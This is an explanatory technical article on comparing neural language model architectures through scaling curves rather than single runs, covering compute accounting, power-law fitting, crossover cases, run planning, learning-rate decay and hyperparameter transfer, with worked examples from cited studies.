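# Comparing neural network architectures by scaling curves instead of single training runs

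## What a scaling curve is, and why one training run can mislead

A neural network's architecture specifies what operations its layers perform, in what order, and how information passes between them. Evidence for a new language model architecture has to come mostly from small models, because a developer can usually afford only one training run at full size. The simplest test is to train the new design and the old one once each, at the same size and on the same text, and choose the one with the smaller error. But the result may not hold at other sizes. A scaling curve shows how a model's error changes with the amount of computation used to train it, based on a series of runs from small to large. By comparing the curves for two architectures, researchers can see whether an advantage grows, holds, shrinks or reverses as models get bigger.

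### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The model's loss is the average over held-out text (text not used in training), measured in nats per token, and lower is better. At a loss of 2 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens is about 13.5 percent, and at 3 nats it is about 5 percent. The loss also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) expected a change of vocabulary or tokenization to rescale the loss by an overall factor, so two architectures need the same tokenizer and the same test text before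 their losses can be compared on one plot.

Three quantities describe the size of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and a common estimate ties the three together:

C ≈ 6ND

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs.

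The 6ND estimate omits the compute that grows with the length of text a model processes at once. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect this compute because most of their models were wide and processed only 1,024 tokens at a time. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling, that 6ND may fail for models that take in 128,000 tokens or more. The omission matters especially when comparing architectures, since many new designs are meant to reduce exactly this compute.

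### The curve and the surface

The usual scaling curve is a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = E + kC^(-a)

In the formula L = E + kC^(-a), L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the irreducible loss, the level that the curve approaches with unlimited compute, and kC^(-a) is the reducible loss. The exponent a sets how fast the reducible loss falls. Multiplying the compute by ten divides the reducible loss by 10^a. The coefficient k sets how high the curve lies at a given exponent. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law without E, though they noted that the loss had to flatten before it reached zero. Later groups added E because it improves the fit, according to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024).

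A second formula keeps model size and data apart. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the surface

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having trained on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these penalties, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

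*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the surface to data reconstructed from a published plot, and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the formula can be used to compare Gopher and Chinchilla, two models with nearly the same training compute. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a parameter penalty of 0.050, a data penalty of 0.132 and a predicted loss of about 2.00. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives penalties of 0.081 and 0.075 and a predicted loss of about 1.97. The smaller model has the lower predicted loss because its compute was divided more evenly between size and data.

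The scaling curve is the path along the surface where a developer picks the best N and D for each compute budget C. Along this path, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so their sum, the reducible loss, is a power law in compute. With the values above, the exponent a is about 0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

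Researchers only partly understand why loss follows a power law. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, suggest that a network uses extra parameters or data to divide its input space into finer regions. If that space has d dimensions, halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many of them, which gives an exponent proportional to 1/d. No theorem determines the curve for real language models, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the power law describes the original Chinchilla data well when fitted to all of it, but predicts held-out large runs worse the further they lie beyond the runs used for the fit.

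### How two architectures can differ

Picture a plot with compute on the horizontal axis and reducible loss on the vertical, both on logarithmic scales, so that equal distances stand for equal multiples. Taking logarithms of the power law gives

log(L − E) = log k − a·log C

which is a straight line with slope −a.

If two architectures differ only in the coefficient, their lines are parallel and the better one saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, so a pair of small runs is enough to tell which will be better at large scale. If the exponents differ, the lines have different slopes and cross at some point, which may fall inside the range that matters. This plot doesn't show differences in irreducible loss, because it subtracts each architecture's own E. On a plot of total loss, the two curves would flatten out at different heights, and the architecture with the lower floor would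 have the lower loss at large enough scale.

The floor, E, is hard to measure from small models, and its estimated value can change which architecture looks better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two placements of normalization, the step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. Pre-norm places it before each sublayer, and post-norm places it after. With a separate E for each version, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those trained, but with one shared E, pre-norm stayed ahead. If E is the entropy of the text, two architectures trained on the same data should share it, but a fitted E also absorbs noise and errors in the formula.

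In the invented figures below, the two models' scaling curves cross. Both models have E = 1.80. Model X has k = 802 and a = 0.15, and model Y has k = 3,128 and a = 0.18.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss of X | Loss of Y | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.40 | 3.60 | X |
| 10^19 | 2.93 | 2.99 | X |
| 10^20 | 2.60 | 2.59 | Y |
| 10^21 | 2.37 | 2.32 | Y |
| 10^22 | 2.20 | 2.14 | Y |

A team that trained each model once at 10^18 FLOPs would see X ahead by 0.2 nats, a wide margin, and would drop Y. But the curves cross near 5 × 10^19 FLOPs, and Y is ahead beyond that point. A single run of each model at 10^20 FLOPs would not help much either, because the gap there is only 0.01 nats, which could easily be chance.

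Scaling curves also cross in measured data. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian et al., 2025) compares CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and MaMMUT, which also learns to write the captions. CLIP made fewer errors at small compute, but MaMMUT made fewer beyond a point somewhere between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs. The order reversed on three training datasets and on both image classification and image retrieval. The two systems differ in training objective as well as architecture, so the crossing cannot be attributed to architecture alone.

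*DataDecide* (2025) tested ways of choosing between recipes for training data and found that eight methods of extrapolating scaling laws were no more efficient than ranking small models at a single size. This suggests that few of the scaling curves crossed. A single-size ranking may therefore be right most of the time, at least for comparing training data, but you can't tell from the ranking alone whether a particular comparison is an exception.

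Researchers often state the distance between two curves as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the old method's compute divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same loss. In the invented example, Y needs about 4.1 × 10^21 FLOPs to match the loss X reaches with 10^22, a gain of 2.4. At 10^18 the gain is 0.52, so Y needs almost twice as much compute as X. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which defined the measure for improvements made after training, starts with the new method's compute and calculates how many times as much the old method would need to match its performance. Calculated this way, the gain at 10^22 is 2.9. The two versions generally give different gains unless the lines are parallel.

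### The architectures that recur

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a summary of the text so far, called its state, from each step to the next. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so training is hard to spread over parallel hardware. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well.

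The transformer, the standard architecture of language models, replaces the running summary with attention, which lets each token draw directly on all the tokens before it. The model can therefore look up any earlier detail, and training can process tokens in parallel. The drawback, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), is that the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, and the memory needed to generate text grows in proportion to the length.

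The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the standard example of a gain that depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both at small sizes and found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. An experiment at only one of these losses would not have shown that the gain grows as the target loss falls.

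Linear-attention and modern recurrent models, such as Mamba (a state-space model) and Gated DeltaNet, return to a state of fixed size but update it by rules simple enough for parallel training. The computation they need grows only in proportion to the length of the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory of one Gated DeltaNet layer at about 1 MiB, compared with 512 MiB for a standard attention layer holding 32,000 tokens. A state that small cannot hold every detail, so these models struggle to copy or recall exact passages.

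Hybrid models mix full-attention layers with layers that need less compute. The latter may be recurrent, use linear attention, or use sliding-window attention, which looks back over only a fixed number of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model built by Merrill and colleagues, has one attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and activates only a few for each token. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient architectures, describes the aim as a large increase in capacity without a proportional increase in computation. Designers can combine mixture-of-experts with any of the other families. For any model that uses it, the N in the compute estimate 6ND has to count only the active parameters.

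### Where the method came from

Scaling curves grew out of learning curves, which plot error against the amount of training data. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured such curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of processor time. Error fell as a power law in all four. Better architectures changed only the offset of the power law, though later work has disputed this finding.

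In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues extended the idea to parameters and compute, and found that some trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its 175 billion parameters.

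Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. They attributed much of the disagreement with the earlier study to its method. That study had used one fixed training length and learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the size of training steps over a run) for every model, which made short runs look worse than they needed to, and many of its models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues later showed that Hoffmann and colleagues' fit of the surface had stopped too early, so the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

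Both groups studied transformers. If choices about schedules, sizes and fitting can change the advice this much for one architecture, they can also produce a false difference between two architectures.

A careful comparison therefore follows a set order. Researchers plan the runs, tune each architecture at every scale, and find the best balance of parameters and training tokens for each. They then fit the curves, estimate the uncertainty, and check whether the curves differ in slope or only in height. From the fits they calculate compute savings and any point where the curves cross, and they train larger models to test the forecast. Early mistakes carry through to the later steps. For example, a badly chosen learning rate in an architecture's smallest runs raises the loss there, which makes the fitted curve too steep.

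## Planning the training runs

A comparison starts with a plan that lists which models to train, on how many tokens and with what settings. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full plan of this kind for a public platform where researchers propose new architectures and test them against shared baselines. Its two baselines, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, both use full attention in one layer out of four. The other three are Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5 and sliding-window layers with a 4,096-token window in OLMo3.

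### Same data, same tokenizer, same test

Both architectures need the same training text, tokenizer and test text. Wang and colleagues draw the training data for their small runs from one sample of 150 billion tokens. Their validation loss is a plain average over eleven text collections, including books, code, encyclopedia articles and Reddit posts, so strength on a single kind of text has little effect on the result.

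The length of the training passages must match too. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern recurrent network, at passage lengths of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. They warn against comparing losses between lengths, because they packed both the training and validation documents into passages of each length, and longer passages had room for longer documents.

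### Budgets, sizes and shapes

A scaling ladder is a series of runs at increasing compute budgets. The ArchSpace ladder has five budgets: 10^18, 3 × 10^18, 10^19, 3 × 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs. Each is about three times the one before, so the points are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. One run at each budget uses 1.44 × 10^20 FLOPs in total, only 44 percent more compute than a single run at 10^20.

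Closer spacing gives more points over the same range. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used twelve compute budgets, each double the one before, from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs. But adding small runs can't replace large ones. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs, the lines led to different predictions because the underlying curve bends. Lourie and colleagues calculated how to divide a fixed compute budget among four scales. In their example, there are many runs at the small scales, but most of the compute goes to a few large runs nearest the target size.

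Researchers have not agreed on a minimum number of data points for fitting a scaling curve. Li and colleagues found that studies used between 4 and several hundred points, mostly fewer than 50, and that only 13 of 51 papers trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) suggests choosing the runs one at a time, using the uncertainty of the current fit to guide each choice.

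At each budget, researchers train several model sizes, because the best size is unknown and may differ between architectures. Wang and colleagues ask for four to six sizes on both sides of the expected best one. Porian and colleagues built 16 models between 5 million and 901 million parameters, each about 1.4 times as large as the last. When they matched the schedule to each budget, they used the seven that would train on 1 to 100 tokens per parameter. If the best model is the smallest or largest tried, the true optimum may lie outside the range. At 10^18 FLOPs, the smallest Qwen3.5 model had the lowest loss, although the fitted curve put the optimum between that model and the next larger one.

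Width (the number of values that represent each token inside the network) and depth (the number of layers) should grow together. If one architecture became mostly deeper and the other mostly wider, the curves would mix the effects of scale and shape. In the Qwen3.5 ladder, the width is 64 times the depth at every size, from 8 layers of width 512 to 28 layers of width 1,792. Porian and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth between 32 and 64.

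Architectures with the same depth and width can have different parameter counts. With 24 layers of width 1,536, Qwen3.5 has 1.21 billion parameters and OLMo3 has 1.00 billion. When Merrill and colleagues compared transformers, Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids, they matched the width and the number of layers and attention heads. They let the parameter counts differ and compared the models by training compute.

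### Counting the compute

The estimate C ≈ 6ND misses attention's comparisons between tokens, because they involve no parameters of their own and so never enter N. In a passage of T tokens, a token can look back at about T/2 others on average. In a layer of width d, comparing a token with those others and then combining them takes about 2Td FLOPs. With the backward pass, the total is 6Td. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, for which the 6ND estimate allows 72d² FLOPs per token. Attention therefore adds the fraction

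6Td / 72d² = T / 12d

At a width of 2,048, the extra compute equals 8 percent of the estimate for passages of 2,048 tokens, 33 percent for 8,192 tokens, and more than 500 percent for 131,072 tokens.

Recurrent and linear-attention layers avoid this growth. The 6ND estimate gives the same compute for a transformer and a linear-attention model with equal N and D, even if the transformer used up to a third more. Beck and colleagues rejected 6ND for this reason and wrote out each architecture's operations separately.

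The error can also distort the slope of the transformer's curve. With 8,192-token passages, the compute that 6ND leaves out of each layer equals 133 percent of the compute it counts at width 512, but only 17 percent at width 4,096. Small transformers therefore appear much too far to the left on the plot and large ones only slightly too far, which stretches the curve sideways and makes it look flatter than it is.

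Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing parameters with M, the exact number of training FLOPs per token, so that C = MD. For their 8-layer models, M exceeds 6N by 21 percent in Qwen3.5 and 25 percent in OLMo3. At 24 layers, the excess is 15 and 19 percent. These errors nearly cancel when the two baselines are compared, since both have few full-attention layers, but they would not cancel in a comparison with a model that uses full attention throughout. Using the exact count also shortens the training runs. A budget of 10^20 FLOPs allows 12.0 billion tokens for the 24-layer Qwen3.5 model and 14.0 billion for its OLMo3 counterpart. Dividing by 6N would have given 13.7 and 16.6 billion, and both runs would have exceeded the budget.

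Compute counts also often omit the output layer, which turns the network's final values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Porian and colleagues calculated that leaving it out, as Kaplan and colleagues did, undercounts compute by about 10 percent for large models and about 90 percent for small ones. When they included it, the exponent relating the best model size to compute fell from 0.84 to 0.71 on one dataset.

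Even detailed FLOP counts follow different conventions, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares several. Kaplan and colleagues counted the comparison of tokens but not the step that combines them. Hoffmann and colleagues counted both steps as if every token could attend to the whole passage. *Distillation Scaling Laws* halves both counts because tokens cannot attend to later ones. The FLOPs counted for attention in the same layer can thus differ by a factor of about two. If a researcher takes compute figures for two architectures from different papers, the difference may come from the papers' counting methods. Of the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 15 did not explain how they counted FLOPs or parameters.

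### Two ways of collecting points

In an IsoFLOP sweep, every run at a given budget uses the same compute, so larger models train on fewer tokens. The sweep shows directly which split between model size and training tokens works best at each budget. The alternative is to fix a set of model sizes and train each one on several token counts. Merrill and colleagues did this with seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter.

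Beck and colleagues used both methods, in 672 runs totaling 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. Their fixed-size runs went from 22 to 2,200 tokens per parameter, far beyond the compute-optimal range. Developers care about that region because a small model trained for a long time takes less compute to use. The researchers could not find the best model size for a given budget directly from the preset ratios, so they also ran IsoFLOP sweeps. A sweep gives little information about long training if most of its points lie near the best balance between model size and data. To fit the whole surface L(N, D), researchers need some points well away from the optimum, where either the parameter penalty or the data penalty dominates.

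Sweeps also need consistent settings. Beck and colleagues found that using larger batches (more text per training step) for larger models shifted parts of the IsoFLOP curve up or down, so they switched to one batch size for all models at a given budget. When they repeated the sweep at 10^20 FLOPs with the batch size doubled, the losses rose but the best model size hardly changed.

### Several points from one run

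The learning rate (the size of the training steps) usually rises during a warmup at the start of training and falls during a decay at the end. The common cosine schedule lowers it along a curve that ends at a planned stopping point. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the middle of such a run has gone through only part of the decay. Its loss therefore does not show what a run planned for that length would have reached, so each token count needs its own run. Matching a cosine schedule to each budget roughly doubled the compute Porian and colleagues needed for an experiment.

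A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the learning rate constant between the warmup and the decay. The constant stretch doesn't depend on the final length of the run, so a researcher can copy a checkpoint from it, run a short decay on the copy and continue the main run. Wang and colleagues decay the rate over the last 20 percent of each run. For a model trained at all five of their budgets, separate runs would use 1.44 × 10^20 FLOPs. With a shared constant stretch, the total would be about a quarter less, with 0.80 × 10^20 for the stretch and 0.29 × 10^20 for the five decays.

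The saving is larger when the token counts are closer together. Merrill and colleagues used a variant in which the learning rate decays at each planned token count and then returns to its high value within a single run. Their token counts double each time, so one run of 8 units replaces separate runs of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, which total 15.5. Seven runs per architecture produced 35 points. These points contain less information than 35 separate runs would, because the five from each run share starting weights, and an unlucky start would affect them all.

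### Why the decay has to finish first

Loss falls steeply once the learning rate starts to decay. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes this using the analogy of a river valley. At a high learning rate, the model bounces between the valley's sides while it moves downstream. The loss reflects how far downstream the model has come only when the rate falls and the model settles towards the river.

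Rankings can reverse during the learning-rate decay. Wang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model eleven times on about 150 billion tokens, with different peak learning rates and batch sizes. Just before the decay, a run with a peak rate of 0.0008 had the lowest loss, and a run with a peak rate of 0.003 and the same batch size ranked eighth. After the decay, the run with the 0.003 peak had the lowest loss and the run with the 0.0008 peak had the highest. The decay lowered the loss by 0.09 to 0.18 nats, depending on the run, while the final losses were all within 0.025 nats of each other.

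All eleven runs used one architecture, but comparisons between architectures carry the same risk. If one architecture works best at a higher learning rate, it will look worse than it is until its learning rate has fully decayed. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found that, at the same settings, larger models gained more from the decay. A curve through undecayed checkpoints would therefore be too flat, because it would miss more of the improvement at large scale.

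Other studies found little harm in skipping the decay. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that generate text by repairing corrupted tokens, and reported that the decay improved the loss by a nearly constant 2.45 percent without changing the best learning rate or batch size. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) found that the ranking of warmup lengths was mostly the same after the decay. Reversals are therefore not inevitable, but a researcher cannot know in advance whether a new architecture will gain as much from the decay as the old one. Checking this requires running the decay on both architectures at several sizes, which uses much of the compute that skipping it would save.

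### Three levels of search

Wang and colleagues offer three settings for testing a proposed architecture on their five budgets. The settings differ in how much the researcher takes from the baseline. The compute figures below are 1.44 × 10^20 FLOPs multiplied by the number of runs at each budget, assuming no schedules are reused.

| Setting | Taken from the baseline | Searched again | Runs | Training compute (FLOPs) |
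|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model size, token count, learning rate, batch size | Nothing | 5 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| 2 | Learning rate, batch size | Four to six model sizes per budget, with matching token counts | 20–30 | 5.8–8.6 × 10^20 |
| 3 | Starting points for the search | Model size and token count, with a 4 × 4 grid of learning rates and batch sizes for each | 320–480 | 0.9–1.4 × 10^22 |

In Setting 1, the baseline's fitted curve gives a target number of FLOPs per token at each budget, and the researcher builds the model that comes closest to it. The match is rarely exact, so the researcher can either take the token count from the baseline's curve and let the budget shift a little, or keep the budget and accept a slight imbalance between model size and token count.

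Setting 1 suits small changes, such as a new way of normalizing, where the best settings probably stay close to the baseline's. If the change is larger, a new architecture that beats the baseline is probably better, because the borrowed settings are the ones that worked best for the baseline. One that loses may only have needed a different size or learning rate.

At 10^18 FLOPs, the best Qwen3.5 run used the 8-layer model, and the best OLMo3 run used a 12-layer model with a loss of 3.517. If a researcher had given OLMo3 the same shape as Qwen3.5's best model, its loss would have been 3.536, and the measured gap between the architectures would have grown from 0.043 to 0.062 nats. Setting 1 would have avoided this mistake, because the target on Qwen3.5's fitted curve is closer to the 12-layer OLMo3 model. At the other four budgets, the best runs of the two architectures had the same number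 of layers.

### What smaller studies leave open

Many comparisons use only two budgets. Two can establish little, as shown by the lowest losses that Wang and colleagues measured at each of their five budgets.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Qwen3.5 loss | OLMo3 loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.4743 | 3.5170 | 0.0427 |
| 3 × 10^18 | 3.2553 | 3.2975 | 0.0422 |
| 10^19 | 3.0346 | 3.0837 | 0.0491 |
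| 3 × 10^19 | 2.8768 | 2.9083 | 0.0315 |
| 10^20 | 2.7127 | 2.7468 | 0.0341 |

A researcher who trained models only at 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs would conclude that Qwen3.5's lead grows with scale, while one who trained only at 10^19 and 3 × 10^19 FLOPs would conclude that it shrinks by a third. Across all five budgets, the lead looks fairly steady, perhaps narrowing a little, and the scatter in the measurements is large enough to explain both wrong conclusions.

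The curve L = E + kC^(-a) has three unknowns, so two points cannot determine it unless the researcher assumes a value for E. Three points determine it exactly, but the curve then passes through all of them, so they cannot reveal a bad fit. Five points leave two extra for checking the fit.

A study that trains every model at the same number of tokens per parameter has a different blind spot. If D is always 20N, the surface from Hoffmann and colleagues becomes

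L = E + A/N^α + (B/20^β)/N^β

The two exponents are close in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the two penalties fall at almost the same rate and the results can barely separate them. Such a study can rank two architectures at that ratio, but it can't show whether the better one uses its parameters or its data more efficiently, or whether the other would do better at a different ratio.

Using a single learning rate and batch size for both architectures leaves a similar doubt. At 10^20 FLOPs, the best Qwen3.5 run used a peak learning rate of 0.002 and batches of about 1 million tokens, while the best OLMo3 run used half of each. Training both architectures with either pair of settings would have put one at a disadvantage, and only a search over learning rate and batch size can show how large that disadvantage is.

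## Tuning each architecture at every scale

After planning the runs, researchers choose a learning rate, a batch size and a weight decay (the fraction by which training shrinks the weights at each step). These settings, called hyperparameters, are not part of the architecture, but they affect the loss, and their best values change with model size. Suppose a researcher finds the best learning rate for a small model and uses it for every larger one. The larger the model, the further its loss ends up above the lowest it could reach, so the scaling curve comes out too flat, just as it would if the architecture had stopped improving. If the same learning rate works better for a rival architecture at large sizes, the two curves may even cross.

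### Two crossovers caused by tuning

Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, produced such crossovers with ordinary transformers. In the first experiment, 6-layer models with widths from 128 to 6,144 each trained for 200,000 steps, or about 26 billion tokens. One series used a constant learning rate of 2/1,024, and the other used 2 divided by the width, so the two rates were equal at a width of 1,024. Up to that width the losses were nearly equal, although the rates differed by a factor of eight at the smallest width. At larger widths the shrinking rate gave lower losses, and the gap grew with width.

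The constant-rate curve also had a kink at a width of 3,072, where the loss spiked early in training. Xiao first tried QK-Norm, an architectural change that normalizes attention's query and key vectors. It removed the spikes and lowered the loss of the larger models. But even with QK-Norm, the shrinking rate did better than the constant one, and without QK-Norm it still reduced the instability. Testing QK-Norm only at the constant rate would have overstated the benefit of the architecture, because part of the gain came from compensating for a bad learning rate.

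In the second experiment, every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models trained for longer. One series used μP, a method for carrying the best learning rate from narrow models to wide ones, with a constant weight decay of 0.000566 per step. The other used a learning rate of 2/width and a weight decay of 0.2/width, which is about a twelfth of the constant value at a width of 4,096. The constant weight decay gave lower losses in small models and higher losses in large ones. It also kept the weights unusually small throughout training, which suggests that the decay was too strong. The two series also used different learning rates, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of weight decay. Xiao could not explain a third crossover, which appeared after a set of changes that included gradient normalization.

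### What μP does and where it fails

Yang and colleagues introduced μP, short for maximal update parameterization, in 2021. It sets the initial weights and the learning rate layer by layer, so that a rate tuned on a narrow model also suits a wide one. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, explain the reasoning. Each unit in a layer adds up C weighted inputs, where C is the width. Adam, the usual optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η. If these changes line up with the inputs, their effects add up instead of cancelling, and the unit's output shifts by about ηC. To keep the shift the same at every width, the learning rate has to fall in proportion:

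η ∝ 1/C

A rate tuned at width 256 would therefore be divided by eight at width 2,048.

Kosson and colleagues measured this alignment in language models and found that the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that, wide layers responded no more strongly to each update than narrow ones, so the updates needed to be the same fraction of the weights at every width. In the common version of the optimizer AdamW, that fraction settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay setting. μP lowers η in wide models, which makes their later updates too small unless λ rises to compensate. The best learning rate transferred well across widths when ηλ was held constant. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP's scaling acts mainly as an extra warmup.

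However, the weight decay that did worse at large scale in Xiao's second experiment also held ηλ constant. The likely reason is training length, since a fixed decay per step adds up to more over a longer run. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes the same conflict. One analysis implies that ηλ should shrink with the square of the width when training is compute-optimal, but *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) leaves the right rule open. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three more published rules, which contradict one another.

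The best learning rate also depends on training length. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that with μP, the best rate transferred across widths but still fell as runs got longer. The paper corrects for this by scaling the rate with the inverse cube root of training length, so a run eight times as long uses half the rate.

### Different architectures need different learning rates

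The theory behind μP does not cover the operations in state-space models such as Mamba. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested μP on seven designs, from pure Mamba to pure transformer, at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. Without μP, the transformer's best learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.0003 over this range, while Mamba's fell only from 0.01 to 0.003. Using a single rate for all widths would therefore have distorted the two scaling curves by different amounts. With μP, each design's best learning rate was the same at every width. This is good evidence that μP can work outside its theory, although the runs were short and neighboring learning rates on the grid differed by about a factor of three. A more elaborate set of rules, derived specifically for state-space models, transferred less well.

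The best learning rate can also differ between architectures of the same size. In *Linear Attention Architectures*, Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) tuned models with 350 million parameters on about 1 billion tokens each. With AdamW, standard attention did best at a learning rate of about 0.0003, and the linear-attention designs at about 0.001. With Muon, a newer optimizer, all of them did best near 0.0003. In the longer comparison, on 15 billion tokens, the recorded default with AdamW for Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention design, was 0.0003. If the short runs are a good guide, that rate was too low and made Gated DeltaNet perform worse than it could have, though longer training may have lowered its best rate.

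Researchers disagree about which family of architectures is more sensitive to the learning rate. Cerruti and colleagues found that standard attention depended most on a good learning rate. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found the opposite on tests of recall and copying, where recurrent models succeeded only in a very narrow range of rates. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found state-space models surprisingly resilient on a similar recall test, but some hybrids made up mostly of state-space layers had a narrow range of optimal rates. A new architecture may therefore be more sensitive than the baseline.

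### Fitted laws for learning rate and batch size

Wang and colleagues fitted separate laws for the two ArchSpace baselines empirically, using a grid of learning rates and batch sizes at each combination of model size and compute budget.

| | Qwen3.5 | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best learning rate | 421 M^(-0.408) D^(-0.152) | 269 M^(-0.389) D^(-0.154) |
| Best batch size (tokens) | 36.8 M^(-0.047) D^(0.485) | 47.3 M^(-0.036) D^(0.457) |

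The best learning rate falls as models grow and train for longer. The best batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and hardly depends on model size. If hardware limits require a different batch size, the best learning rate scales with the square root of the batch size.

The fit also gives the cost of a wrong learning rate. At the best batch size, the extra loss is

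ΔL = h(r + 1/r − 2)

where r is the rate used divided by the best rate, and h sets how steeply the loss rises. For Qwen3.5, h is about 0.025 at 10^18 FLOPs and 0.012 at 10^20. Over the same range, the best learning rate falls by a factor of 3.5. The next table uses these laws to calculate what would have happened if Wang and colleagues had kept Qwen3.5's best rate from 10^18 FLOPs at every budget, while still tuning OLMo3.

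| Training compute (FLOPs) | Measured Qwen3.5 lead | Extra loss from the fixed rate | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.0427 | 0 | 0.0427 |
| 3 × 10^18 | 0.0422 | 0.0019 | 0.0403 |
| 10^19 | 0.0491 | 0.0069 | 0.0422 |
| 3 × 10^19 | 0.0315 | 0.0130 | 0.0185 |
| 10^20 | 0.0341 | 0.0208 | 0.0133 |

The lead would have shrunk by more than two-thirds, and a researcher extending the curves would have expected OLMo3 to overtake soon.

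### When a baseline's settings can be reused

The predicted learning rates differed from the best measured ones by an average of 35.1 percent for Qwen3.5 and 23.1 percent for OLMo3. These errors have little effect because the loss barely changes near the best rate, which also makes the exact optimum hard to find. By the formula above, a 35 percent error at 10^20 FLOPs raises the loss by only 0.001 to 0.002 nats. Wang and colleagues use the predictions as starting points for a search and choose the final settings by measured loss.

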